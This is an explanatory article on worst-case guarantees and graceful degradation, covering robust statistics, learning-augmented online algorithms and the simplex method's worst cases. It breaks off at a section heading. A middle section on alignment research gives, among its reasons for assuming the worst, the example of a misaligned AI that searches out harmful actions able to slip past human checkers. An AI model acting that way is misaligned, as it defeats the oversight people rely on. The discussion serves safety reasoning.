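# Worst-case guarantees and graceful degradation in algorithm design and AI alignment research

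## What the two aims promise, and what a counterexample shows

An algorithm is a fixed procedure that turns an input into an output, such as a jumbled list into a sorted one or a description of a situation into an action. Computer scientists commonly describe how badly an algorithm can do in two ways. A *worst-case guarantee* is a bound on performance that holds for every input in a stated class. *Graceful degradation* means that performance falls slowly and predictably as an assumption behind the algorithm becomes less accurate. Both aims also appear in AI alignment research, the study of how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend. Developers can test an AI system in only some of the situations it will meet, and the objective they train it on only approximates what they intend.

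The two aims can conflict. Protecting against the worst input often worsens performance on ordinary inputs, and a procedure tuned to ordinary inputs may fail badly on a rare one. Researchers find where the aims conflict mainly by looking for *counterexamples*, single instances on which a claim or an algorithm fails.

A worst-case guarantee has the form loss(A, x) ≤ C for every input x in a class X, where loss(A, x) is the loss of algorithm A on x and C is a fixed number. The guarantee limits the loss only on inputs in X, so the loss on other inputs can take any value without making the theorem false. One machine-learning researcher built a method on a few statistical assumptions, with worst-case assumptions about everything else. The researcher later judged it far too brittle for practical use because real data did not satisfy the statistical assumptions.

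To state graceful degradation, a designer needs a measure e of how far the assumption fails, with e = 0 when it holds exactly. The bound is then loss(A, x) ≤ f(e), where f never decreases as e grows. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of algorithms that use fallible predictions, adopts a definition of this kind. Its e is the error of the prediction, and its loss is the algorithm's expected cost divided by the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the instance. The definition does not require f to be continuous, since errors may be whole numbers and published bounds may be piecewise. A function that equals 1 at e = 0 and 1,000 everywhere else would therefore satisfy it. An algorithm that actually behaved that way would be *brittle*, meaning that it would lose most of its promised performance after an arbitrarily small violation of the assumption.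 Graceful degradation in the ordinary sense therefore also requires f to stay near f(0) while e is small.

Neither aim implies the other. A floor limits the loss to C, but the loss may jump from almost nothing to C as soon as the error e exceeds zero. Conversely, f(e) = 1 + e rises gradually but has no upper limit, so it provides no floor. Zhao and colleagues point out that an algorithm can have the best attainable pair of guarantees for perfect and arbitrary predictions and still not limit how much a small error worsens performance. In their field, consistency means performance under an exact prediction, robustness means performance under an arbitrary one, and smoothness means a bound that depends on the size of the error between those extremes.

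### Mean and median

Suppose a laboratory measures the same length eleven times and gets 9.5, 9.6, 9.7 and so on up to 10.5. The mean and the median, which is the sixth value in order of size, are both 10.0. If a recording fault turns the 10.5 into 1,000,000, the mean jumps to about 90,918, but the median stays at 10.0 because the sixth value has not changed. If the fault had changed the 9.5 to 1,000,000 instead, the median would have moved to 10.1.

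Statisticians compare estimators by their *breakdown point*, the share of bad data an estimator can tolerate before bad values can move the estimate arbitrarily far. The mean's breakdown point is zero, because a single bad reading can do this however many good ones there are. The median's approaches one half in large samples. Here the median tolerates five bad readings out of eleven. If five readings become 1,000,000, the median is the sixth value in order, which is the largest good reading. With six bad readings, the sixth value is itself bad. The median therefore has a worst-case guarantee that for every sample in the class X, those with at most five bad readings, the estimate lies between the smallest and largest good readings.

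The median protects against bad readings, but it is less precise than the mean when every reading is good and the noise follows the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Its efficiency in large samples is 2/π, or about 0.64, so the median of 100 readings is roughly as precise as the mean of 64. A compromise is to drop the smallest and largest readings and average the other nine. On the faulty sample, this trimmed mean gives 10.0. It can tolerate one bad reading, but not two at the same end.

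Whether the mean degrades gracefully depends on what e measures. If e is the size of the error in one reading, the mean shifts by exactly e/11, so an error of 1.1 moves it by 0.1 and an error of 11 moves it by 1. This shift is slow and predictable but has no limit. If e is instead the number of bad readings, the mean goes from accurate at e = 0 to arbitrarily wrong at e = 1, even though the data and procedure are the same. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues allow comparisons between error-dependent bounds only when the bounds use the same definition of error, scaling and benchmark.

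A designer also cannot get a worst-case guarantee by using the unsafe method only rarely. Suppose the laboratory chooses at random, reporting the median 99 times in 100 and the mean otherwise. Its expected error on the faulty sample is still about 909, and grows in proportion to the bad reading. The survey makes the same point about random mixtures in general. If an algorithm with no worst-case bound has some fixed chance of running, the mixture has no worst-case bound either.

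### What a counterexample refutes

The sample with the reading of 1,000,000 is enough on its own to refute a claim about every sample, such as the claim that the mean of eleven readings lies within 1 of the true value whenever ten of them are good. Refuting every numerical bound at once takes a family of samples, in which a number M replaces 1,000,000. As M grows, the error of the mean eventually exceeds any fixed bound.

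The counterexample doesn't show how common the bad case is. The fault adds about 0.09 to the average error of the mean if it affects one sample in a million, and about 91 if it affects one in a thousand. An *average-case* claim concerns expected performance over a stated distribution of inputs, so it depends on how often the bad case occurs as well as how large the error is. It may therefore still hold when a counterexample disproves the corresponding worst-case claim.

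The counterexample also leaves open whether another algorithm avoids the failure, and here the median does. Ruling out every alternative requires a *lower bound*, a proof that no algorithm of a given kind can do better than a stated level. The measurement example gives a simple one. Suppose five readings lie near 10 and six lie near 1,000,000. The true length could be 10, with six bad readings, or 1,000,000, with five. The data are identical in both cases, so any procedure must give the same answer. A procedure that can always withstand six bad readings can also withstand five, so its answer would have to be close to both 10 and 1,000,000. This is impossible, so the median's tolerance of five bad readings out of eleven is the best possible.

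However, a lower bound applies only to a particular class of procedures. The argument just given covers those that must work whatever the true length is, so someone who knows in advance that the length is under 100 can discard the six huge readings and answer correctly without contradicting the proof. Because lower bounds depend on such assumptions, Zhao and colleagues count an algorithm's guarantee as matched by a lower bound only if the two results share the same kind of prediction, adversary, error measure, benchmark and computational limits. For a method that chooses among several predictors but may consult only one per round, their survey does not record a match, even though the two bounds agree except for logarithmic factors.

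### Who chooses first

Whether a claim about an algorithm is true can depend on whether people choose the algorithm's settings before or after they choose the problem. Gradient descent is a simple example. It looks for the lowest point of a curve by taking repeated steps downhill, and the designer sets a step size s. On the curve (L/2)x², whose lowest point is at x = 0 and whose steepness depends on L, each step multiplies x by 1 − sL.

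If the designer knows that L = 10 before choosing a step size, they can pick s = 0.1. The multiplier is then zero, and the method reaches the lowest point in one step. But if the designer commits to s = 0.1 first, an opponent can pick L = 30. The multiplier is then −2, so x changes sign and doubles in size at every step. Each problem of this form has a step size that works, but no single step size works for all of them.

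The curve with L = 30 is a counterexample to the claim that 0.1 is always a safe step size. It is not evidence against tuning the step size for each problem. A designer who wants a fixed step size can still get a guarantee by restricting the class of problems. With s = 0.1, the method converges for every positive L up to 10. A published counterexample to Adam, a widely used relative of gradient descent, also raises the question of whether the settings are chosen before or after the problem.

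Algorithms with predictions have a comparable setting, a trust parameter that controls how closely they follow the prediction. In the framework that Zhao and colleagues use, the designer fixes this parameter before seeing the unrevealed part of the instance. The designer can't base it on the prediction's actual error, which becomes known only later. A rule that adjusts trust while the algorithm runs needs a signal that is available in time, and it needs its own proof.

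### Low and high stakes

How much a designer should give up for a worst-case guarantee depends on how much harm a single failure can do. In *Low Stakes Alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care instead about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. A situation is not low-stakes if an AI system could quickly corrupt its own training process or seize control of resources from people. In a *high-stakes* setting, a single mistake can be catastrophic.

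Christiano also gives a formal version. The goal is for a system that makes T decisions to achieve a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve. Here ρ is the most utility that one decision can destroy if the system behaves as an aligned one would from then on, k is the number of decisions that pass before training can take account of new data, and the O leaves out a constant factor. If that factor is 1, ρ = 1 and k = 10, the permitted shortfall is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision, so the permitted average loss shrinks as deployment goes on. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, the bound is worthless because it permits that loss.

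The argument that good average performance suffices in this setting rests on adding up the losses at each step. The loss at a step is the difference in expected utility between an aligned system's output and the actual output, assuming aligned behaviour from then on. The expected utility after the actual output at one step equals the expected utility of an aligned output at the next, so the intermediate terms cancel and the losses sum to exactly the total shortfall. Training on the decisions that actually arise is meant to keep this sum small. When the kind of input changes, the system may do badly until retraining corrects it, but by assumption its mistakes before then lose little utility.

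Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training on a stream of examples, is known to satisfy a √T bound of this sort if the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The loss functions of neural networks are not convex. Christiano gives heuristic reasons to expect something similar for them but acknowledges that he has no proof. He also assumes a perfect training objective, to separate the search for a good objective from the problem of rare disastrous inputs. The low-stakes condition describes the setting, not the AI system, so a designer cannot satisfy it merely by supposing that the system will behave well.

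A low-stakes situation can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change must happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do great damage there if people could not understand the pieces. Conversely, a system that never takes a catastrophic action may still do a great deal of small harm. Christiano divides the alignment problem roughly into the low-stakes part and handling catastrophes, and says that he can define the first but does not quite know how to formulate the second.

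### Reasons for assuming the worst

One obvious reason to plan for the worst case is that a single mistake can be catastrophic. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has argued that people in the field assume the worst for several distinct reasons, which they often confuse. He listed these reasons after noticing the confusion in his own thinking.

Shlegeris's central distinction is between an opponent who searches for a failure and a process that meets one by chance. Suppose a misaligned AI system proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers. The system will probably find a harmful action that all ten miss, even though harmful actions are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, because it searches for them. Some researchers believe that most of the models that training could produce are misaligned. If they are right, the outlook is bad because misaligned models are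 common, not because training searches for them. If half of the models that training might find were aligned, Shlegeris says, the chance of a good outcome would be one half.

Suppose a system fails on 10 of 10 million possible inputs. Someone who draws inputs at random will hit a failure about once in a million draws, while an opponent who can search all the inputs will hit one on the first attempt. Repairing nine of the ten failures reduces the random risk by 90 per cent, but the opponent's success rate stays the same because one failure remains.

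Computer security depends on the same distinction. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, one character asks why it is so much harder to keep intruders out of a computer than to stop it from crashing, given that programmers want both. The other replies that a device on the Internet may face intelligent adversaries, who can find strange interactions between its parts that the programmers never considered.

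Some cases fall between deliberate opposition and chance. A reader of Shlegeris's list observed that ordinary software users don't want to break a program, but pursuing their own goals tends to lead them to use it in unusual ways. Another reader described developers who keep running training until a dangerous model turns up. Nobody need be looking for such a model, and each run may carry only a tiny risk, but enough runs will eventually produce one.

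Shlegeris's other reasons involve weaker claims about how things will actually go. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know this is usually false. They do so because a method that works under constant surveillance also works without it, and because the assumption is simple to state. Christiano relies on similar reasoning when he tests alignment proposals by looking for any plausible story in which they fail.

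A further reason for pessimistic assumptions applies only to people who are fairly optimistic. If the probability of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as alignment research advances, extra work raises that probability most where success and failure are about equally likely, because the curve is steepest there. A researcher who thinks catastrophe improbable should then concentrate on scenarios worse than the ones they expect, and one who thinks it very probable should concentrate on better ones.

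Unlikely failures can also add up. Shlegeris does not expect a terrorist to infiltrate the people who label training data, but he thinks there may be a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of occurring, the probability of at least one occurring would be about 63 per cent. A software engineer described from experience a mortgage company whose application relied on a dozen outside services. Each service worked at least 95 per cent of the time, but the application was often down. If each worked exactly 95 per cent of the time and failed independently, all twelve would work at once only 54 per cent of the time. The last item on the list is people's general tendency to plan too optimistically.

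One reviewer called the list fairly banal, found no thread connecting its items, and said it mentioned the logistic curve without properly explaining it. The reviewer also thought it gave stock replies to the charge of far-fetchedness instead of setting out the deeper differences between the arguments. The complaint about the missing thread is only partly fair, because the list includes Mary Phuong's suggested division between reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to work on the cases where they do. The opponent is a reason of the first kind, and the cryptographer's assumption is a reason of the second. Another reader objected to the phrase "worst case", arguing that security thinking requires realistic probabilities, adjusted for an intelligent agent's ability to make an improbable event happen on purpose.

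The most substantial objection came from a machine-learning researcher whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions. The researcher expected most such assumptions to make the alignment problem impossible to solve, and had more hope for assumptions grounded in experiment, many of which might continue to hold for far more capable systems. A precedent in machine learning is the no-free-lunch theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. The researcher also doubted that the steepness of the logistic curve is enough to decide where to work, because a scenario's tractability and the number of people already working on it also matter.

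Another participant answered that it depends on the goal. No learner can guarantee accurate predictions on every possible sequence of data, but on suitable problems a learner can guarantee low *regret*, even if an opponent picks the data. Low regret means that over the whole sequence the learner does almost as well as the best fixed rule in some stated set. The √T bound behind Christiano's low-stakes goal is such a guarantee.

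## Ski rental and trading with an unreliable forecast

An *online algorithm* receives its input piece by piece and must act on each piece before seeing the next. Its *competitive ratio* is the largest value, over all inputs, of its cost divided by the lowest cost achievable by someone who knew the whole input in advance. An algorithm with a competitive ratio of 2 never costs more than twice what perfect foresight would have cost. Perfect foresight is a harder standard than the best fixed rule, which is used for regret.

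Because this guarantee covers every input, the algorithms that achieve it are cautious and do not use forecasts, even ones that are usually right. In 2018 two groups, Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, and Purohit and colleagues, began the systematic study of *learning-augmented algorithms*, which take a forecast, typically from a machine-learning model, without assuming it is accurate.

Let x be the quantity to forecast, such as the length of a season, and let y be the forecast. Consistency is the worst competitive ratio when y = x, and robustness is the worst competitive ratio over all x and y. Smoothness here means that the ratio worsens gradually as y moves away from x.

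### Renting or buying skis

In the ski-rental problem, skis cost 1 a day to rent or 10 to buy, and the skier finds out how long the season is only when it ends. A skier who knew the length in advance would buy at once if the season lasted at least 10 days and otherwise rent throughout, so the lowest possible cost is the smaller of 10 and the season's length in days.

Without a forecast, the best fixed plan is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. At worst it costs 19 when 10 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.9. Buying on any other day has a higher worst-case ratio. A skier who buys on day 5 pays 14 if the season ends that evening, when renting would have cost 5, and one who waits until day 15 may pay 24 instead of 10. For a purchase price B, the best ratio is 2 − 1/B. A skier who picks the day at random can lower the expected ratio to about 1.58 when B is large.

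Purohit and colleagues' rule uses a forecast and a trust setting λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. If the forecast is for at least B days, the skier buys at the start of day λB; otherwise, the skier buys at the start of day B/λ. Both day numbers are rounded up. With B = 10 and λ = 0.5, these are days 5 and 20.

| Season in days | Lowest possible cost | Cost after a long forecast (buy on day 5) | Cost after a short forecast (buy on day 20) |
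|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 14 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| 19 | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| 20 or more | 10 | 14 | 29 |

The skier pays 14 instead of 10, a ratio of 1.4, when a long forecast is right, and the lowest possible cost when a short forecast is right. The worst mistakes are a long forecast before a season of 5 days, with a ratio of 2.8, and a short forecast before a season of 20 days or more, with a ratio of 2.9.

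The rule's general bounds are 1 + λ for consistency and 1 + 1/λ for robustness, or 1.5 and 3 here. The actual ratios are slightly lower because a skier who buys at the start of a day saves that day's rent. The rule improves on the 1.9 available without a forecast if the forecast is right, but it can do considerably worse if the forecast is wrong. A smaller λ puts more trust in the forecast and widens the gap between the bounds, which are 1.1 and 11 at λ = 0.1. Zhao and colleagues note a matching lower bound for large B, so no deterministic rule can improve one of these numbers without worsening the other, and the pair is called *Pareto-optimal*.

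The rule is also smooth, with a ratio of at most 1 + λ + |x − y|/((1 − λ)·OPT), where OPT is the lowest possible cost. If the forecast is 10 days and the season lasts 8, the skier pays 14 instead of 8, a ratio of 1.75, and the bound is 2. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) replaces the factor 1/(1 − λ) with the smaller 1 + λ, which lowers the bound in this example to about 1.88.

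If a short forecast is right, the season ends before day 10, so planning to buy on day 10 costs the same as planning to wait until day 20. If the forecast is wrong, buying on day 10 limits the ratio to 1.9 instead of 2.9. Li, Christianson and Li (2025) therefore choose day 10 in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*. They look for the best available pair of guarantees at each value of the forecast, whereas earlier work looked only for the best pair overall.

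But their choice does worse when the error is small. Suppose the forecast is 9 days and the season lasts 10. Waiting until day 20 to buy costs 10, the least possible, while buying on day 10 costs 19. For a forecast of 12 days, their rule is to rent for all 12 days and buy on day 13 if the season continues. This costs 12 if the forecast is exact but 22 if the season lasts one day longer. Buying on day 5 costs 14 in both cases.

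Benomar and Perchet show that after a short forecast, the purchase day can lie anywhere between 10 and 20 without changing the overall bounds of 1.5 and 3. As the day moves towards 10, their bound for small errors gets steeper. Day 20 is the smoothest choice, but they find that it raises the average cost if the forecast leads to the right decision between renting and buying with some fixed probability of at least one half.

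### Choosing one price

In one-max search, a trader sees a series of prices between 1 and 100 and can accept only one. The trader cannot return to a refused price, and refusing them all may leave a payoff of 1. The usual measure of performance is the payoff divided by the best price in the series, so larger values are better.

Without a forecast, the trader should accept the first price of at least 10. If such a price appears, the trader gets at least 10, and the best price is at most 100. If none appears, the trader gets at least 1, and the best price is below 10. Either way, the trader gets at least a tenth of the best price, and no deterministic rule guarantees a larger fraction.

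Suppose the trader has a forecast of the best price and wants a robustness of 0.02, meaning at least 2 per cent of the best price however wrong the forecast is. The threshold for accepting a price then can't exceed 50. With a threshold of 60, for example, prices could peak at 59 and fall to 1, leaving the trader with less than 2 per cent of the best price. But even if the forecast is 100 and correct, prices may pass through 50 on their way up, and the trader has to accept there, so the best possible consistency is 0.5. In general, consistency times robustness times the highest possible price is at most 1. *Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that reaches this limit.

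Many thresholds keep both guarantees. Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025) worked out the whole set in *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search*. In this example, the threshold must be between 2 and 50, and for a forecast y of 2 or more it must also be between y/2 and y. A trader with a forecast of 50 can therefore use any threshold from 25 to 50.

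Sun and colleagues' threshold rises linearly to about 25.5 as the forecast approaches 50, then jumps to 50 when the forecast reaches 50 and stays there. Suppose the forecast is 50 but the best price is 49.9. The trader refuses 49.9, the price falls to 1, and the payoff is 1, or 2 per cent of the best price. A forecast error of 0.2 per cent has reduced the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.02. Benomar and Perchet proved that the same thing can happen with an arbitrarily small error, so the algorithm is brittle.

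Benomar and colleagues repair it by continuing the straight line up to a forecast of 100, where the line reaches 50. For a forecast y of 2 or more, the threshold is then about 1.02 + 0.49y. With a forecast of 50 the threshold is about 25.5, so a trader who sees prices rise to 49.9 will have accepted at least 25.5, or 51 per cent of the best price. Consistency stays at 0.5 and robustness at 0.02.

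Their bound measures the error by a ratio E, the smaller of y/p and p/y, where p is the best price. An exact forecast has E = 1. If θ is the highest possible price and r the robustness, the trader's share of the best price is at least

max(r, E^s/(rθ)), with s = max(1, ln θ / ln(rθ) − 2).

With θ = 100 and r = 0.02, the exponent s is about 4.64 and the bound is max(0.02, 0.5·E^4.64). The guarantee declines gradually but fairly steeply as E falls, from 0.495 in the example above, where E = 0.998, to 0.31 at E = 0.9, 0.18 at E = 0.8, and the floor of 0.02 at E = 0.5.

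Benomar and colleagues also prove that no Pareto-optimal algorithm can have a bound of this form with a smaller exponent. For example, when the forecast is 100, every such algorithm must set its threshold at exactly 50, because the threshold must be at least 100/2 and at most 50. If the best price is just under 50, the payoff may be 1, which is 2 per cent of the best price at E = 0.5. A valid bound therefore needs 0.5·0.5^s to be no more than 0.02, so s must be at least 4.64. The two results match for r up to θ^(−2/3), about 0.046 here. For a higher floor, the algorithm is still smooth, but a smaller exponent may exist.

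The steepness depends partly on how one measures the error. For the absolute error, the same paper gives a bound of 0.5 − 0.49·|p − y|/p in this example and shows that its slope is the best possible at every level of robustness. If the forecast is 60 and the best price is 50, the bound with the exponent guarantees 21 per cent of the best price, and the absolute-error bound guarantees 40 per cent. The threshold is actually about 30.4, so the trader gets at least 61 per cent. Both bounds hold for the same algorithm, but each is exact only on its own worst cases.

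Smoothness also gives a bound on average performance. Suppose the best price is fixed and the forecast falls at random within a distance d on either side of it. If d is small, the expected share of the best price is at least about (1/(rθ)) · (1 − s·d/(2p)). With a best price of 50 and d = 1, the guarantee of 0.5 falls by less than 5 per cent. Consistency and robustness alone give no similar bound, because a random forecast is almost never exact.

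Benomar and colleagues compared the two thresholds on artificial and real prices. The artificial prices climbed steadily to a peak and then dropped to the lowest price, which is the worst case for this problem. With a small random error in the forecast, the older algorithm's worst result dropped sharply, while the smooth algorithm's declined slowly. The second test used Bitcoin prices from 2020 to 2024, cut into ten-week windows. To control the forecast error, they mixed each window's true highest price with the highest price of the preceding ten weeks. Again, the older algorithm's result fell quickly to its floor, while the smooth algorithm's declined gradually.

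These results confirm the theory under harsh conditions. The researchers replaced the last price in three out of four Bitcoin windows, on average, with the lowest price in the whole dataset, and recorded the worst result among 100 windows. The test shows what happens when a crash follows a refused offer, but not how often a real trader would face that situation.

### Selling a little at a time

In one-way trading, the trader starts with one unit of a currency, can exchange any part of it at each rate, and must exchange whatever is left at the last rate. This is easier than having to exchange everything at once, because selling in pieces spreads the risk. With rates between 1 and 100, the best guarantee without a forecast rises from 10 per cent of the highest rate to about 28 per cent.

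A forecast of the highest rate is harder to use safely in one-way trading. *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that every Pareto-optimal algorithm for this problem is brittle, meaning that for any forecast error, however small, there is a series of rates on which the algorithm does no better than its worst-case guarantee.

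Suppose the trader insists on a floor of 25 per cent and the forecast is 100. The rate could collapse to 1 at any moment, so as it rises the trader must keep selling enough to secure a quarter of the current rate. But every sale below 100 reduces the final total if the forecast is right. A trader who wants the best possible consistency therefore sells only the minimum, which is still about 87 per cent of the currency by the time the rate nears 100.

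If the rate reaches 100, the trader sells the remaining 13 per cent there and finishes with about 37.5, the limit that Sun and colleagues proved for the problem. If the rate stops at 99.9 and then collapses, the trader finishes with about 25, less than the 28 per cent available with no forecast.

The algorithm for one-max search can be repaired because several thresholds are equally good when the forecast is 50. In one-way trading with a forecast of 100, achieving the best consistency requires selling a specific amount at every rate along the way. A trader who sells a little more in case the forecast is slightly too high departs from the optimal curve.

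The loss in this example is much smaller than in one-max search, though. The trader's share drops from 37 to 25 per cent, while the share of the trader who refused 49.9 drops from 50 to 2 per cent. The harm from brittleness therefore depends on how low the floor is.

### Remedies and their costs

Elenter and colleagues let the trader decide in advance how performance should degrade when the forecast is wrong. The trader draws up a *profile*, which divides the possible values of the highest rate into ranges and sets the worst acceptable ratio for each, with the strictest limit around the forecast. An algorithm then checks whether any strategy can meet the profile and, if so, returns one. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of ranges. If no strategy can meet the profile, a search finds the smallest factor by which to relax all the limits so that one can.

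They tested a profile with a floor of 25 per cent and one stricter requirement, which applied when the highest rate was within 10 per cent of the forecast. They used 100 artificial worst-case series, with the highest rates drawn at random from that band. The profile did 20 to 50 per cent better than Sun and colleagues' algorithm when the highest rate was below the forecast, and 10 to 20 per cent worse when it was above. The average gain was 22 per cent, but a trader whose forecasts tend to be too low would gain less or even lose.

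The profile also gives up some performance when the forecast is exact. Because the profile consists of steps, performance can still drop suddenly at the edge of the band, and only adding more ranges makes the steps smaller. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, add that profiles provide no common scale for comparing two algorithms.

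Another remedy is to choose the threshold at random. For one-max search with a forecast of 50 or more, Benomar and Perchet replace the threshold of 50 with 50·e^(−ρU), where U is a random number between 0 and 1 and the designer chooses ρ. With ρ = 1, the threshold falls between about 18.4 and 50. If the best price is 49.9, the trader then has only a 0.2 per cent chance of setting the threshold above it.

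Randomisation multiplies both guarantees by (1 − e^(−ρ))/ρ. At ρ = 1 the consistency falls from 0.5 to 0.32 and the robustness from 0.02 to 0.013. At ρ = 0.1 they fall by only about 5 per cent, but the bound then drops ten times as fast as the error grows. The guarantees also hold only in expectation, so an unlucky trader can still end up with 1. The deterministic threshold of Benomar and colleagues avoids both drawbacks, which makes randomisation hard to justify for this problem.

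Randomisation works better in line search, where someone looks for a target on a line without knowing its direction or distance. The standard method is to go a short way in one direction, return, go twice as far in the other, and so on. It never takes more than nine times the direct distance. A searcher with a forecast of the target's position can choose the turning points so that one falls on the forecast position. If the forecast is exact, this reduces the factor to 3. But if the target lies just beyond the forecast, the searcher turns back just before reaching it and makes a long trip the other way first, and the factor returns to 9.

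Benomar and Perchet solve this by having the searcher aim a random distance past the forecast. If the overshoot averages 10 per cent, consistency worsens only a little, with the expected factor for an exact forecast rising from 3 to at most 3.2. For a forecast that falls 1 per cent short, the expected factor is at most 4.4. The limit of 9 still holds on every run, not just on average.

Designers can also build in a fixed tolerance for error. When the forecast is fairly low, Li and colleagues' one-max algorithm sets its threshold equal to the forecast, so a trader with a correct forecast of 8 gets 8. If the best price is instead 7.9, no price reaches the threshold and the trader gets only 1. With a tolerance of 0.2, their error-tolerant version lowers the threshold to 7.8, and the trader gets at least 7.8 whenever the best price is between 7.8 and 8.2.

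This version keeps the same two guarantees, 0.5 and 0.02, and the first now holds for any error up to the tolerance. But an exact forecast of 8 now guarantees the trader only 7.8. If the best price is 7.7, the trader still gets 1, because the sudden drop has moved to the edge of the tolerance. Li and colleagues distinguish error tolerance from smoothness for this reason. Angelopoulos and colleagues object that earlier designs of this type do worse than others over a wide range of errors, especially when the forecast is very accurate, and that someone has to know or guess the likely error.

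Li and colleagues tested their algorithms on the VIX, an index of stock-market volatility. A simulated trader sold one unit on one day of each month from 2020 to 2024, using the previous month's highest value as the forecast. Overall, the error-tolerant algorithm earned 87.2 per cent of what a trader with perfect hindsight would have earned, and their other algorithm earned 85.7 per cent. The alternatives all earned between 82.4 and 84.4 per cent, including the algorithms of Sun and colleagues, those of Benomar and colleagues, and a trader who always trusted the forecast.

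The differences are small because the researchers added no crashes to the data and averaged the score over five years. Both older algorithms did best with λ = 1, which makes them ignore the forecast. The researchers also took the lowest and highest possible prices from the same five years, which a real trader could not have known at the start.

Angelopoulos and colleagues choose among algorithms whose performance curves cross by comparing each one with an ideal algorithm that knows the input but must respect the same robustness limit. The designer assigns a weight to each size of error and picks the algorithm with the smallest maximum weighted distance from the ideal, or the smallest average distance. Suitable weights reproduce both the Pareto-optimal algorithms and the error-tolerant ones. In ski rental, if every error is possible and all have equal weight, the method gives the same plan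 as having no forecast, which is to buy when the rent paid equals the purchase price.

They also propose a risk-sensitive measure for forecasts that are probability distributions. It averages the cost over only the worst outcomes, and a parameter α sets the share of outcomes included. At α = 0 it is the ordinary expected cost, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the worst cost within the range of the forecast.

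## The simplex method and the inputs built to defeat it

A wrong forecast costs the skier or the trader money. The simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, keeps going until it has the best answer, so a bad input only makes it slower.

Suppose a workshop makes two products. A unit of A earns 4 and takes 4 hours, and a unit of B earns 2 and takes 1 hour. The workshop has 25 hours and can sell at most 5 units of A. Finding its most profitable plan means solving a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a weighted sum of quantities subject to limits on other weighted sums of them.

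On a graph of A against B, the possible plans fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (5, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 25). Profit changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so no plan inside the region beats the best corner. Here the best corner is (0, 25), where making 25 units of B gives a profit of 50. With more products the region becomes a *polytope*, the counterpart of a polygon in higher dimensions, and the best plan is still at a corner.

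George Dantzig introduced the simplex method in 1947. It starts at one corner of the region, moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a higher profit, and repeats until no neighbour is better. Because the region is convex (it has no dents), that last corner has the highest profit anywhere in it. When several edges would raise the profit, a *pivot rule* chooses among them. Dantzig's rule takes the edge that adds the most profit per unit of the quantity being increased.

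In practice, the number of steps the simplex method takes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the linear program (Bach and Huiberts, 2025, *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*). Theorists have struggled to explain this because the method takes exponentially many steps on some programs.

### The Klee–Minty cube

Victor Klee and George Minty published the first such program in 1972. The workshop matches the version in Greenberg's *Klee-Minty Polytope Shows Exponential Time Complexity of Simplex Method* (1997) if we add a product C, which earns 1 per unit, and a limit of 125 kg of material. Each unit of A uses 8 kg, each unit of B 4 kg and each unit of C 1 kg. The region is now a squashed cube, and Dantzig's rule visits all eight corners when it starts from no production.

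| Step | A | B | C | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 65 | 95 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 85 | 105 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 125 | 125 |

The rule starts with A because A earns the most per unit, although the workshop can sell only 5 of them. Step 3 then cuts production of A to zero. Making one fewer unit of A loses 4 but frees four hours, enough to make four units of B, which earn 8.

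In the first four plans the workshop makes no C, so its profit is 4A + 2B. In the last four it uses all its material, so C = 125 − 8A − 4B and the profit is 125 − (4A + 2B). This reverses the ranking of the four combinations of A and B, so the rule goes back through them in the opposite order. Each product added in this pattern doubles the number of corners and makes the rule go through all the earlier combinations twice, so with d products it takes 2^d − 1 steps. At a million steps a second, 50 products would take about 36 years.

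The cube shows that Dantzig's rule is not fast on every linear program, but other rules can solve the cube quickly. A rule that picks the smallest gain per unit starts with C and finishes in one step, which readers can check on the interactive page *Klee-Minty Example*. Dantzig's rule also takes one step if the workshop measures each product as a share of the most it could make. The gains are then 20, 50 and 125, so the rule picks C first.

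Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, report that researchers have found programs with exponentially long walks for almost every deterministic pivot rule. In 1979 W. H. Cunningham proposed a rule that considers the variables in rotation, which avoids exponential time on cubes of the Klee–Minty kind. David Avis and Oliver Friedmann later found a family of programs on which Cunningham's rule does take exponential time.

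Nobody has proved that every pivot rule must fail in this way. For d variables and n constraints, the best worst-case bound that Bach and Huiberts list is 2^O(√(d log(1 + n/d))) expected steps, for a randomised rule. This bound grows more slowly than an exponential in d but faster than any polynomial.

### Two methods with a guarantee

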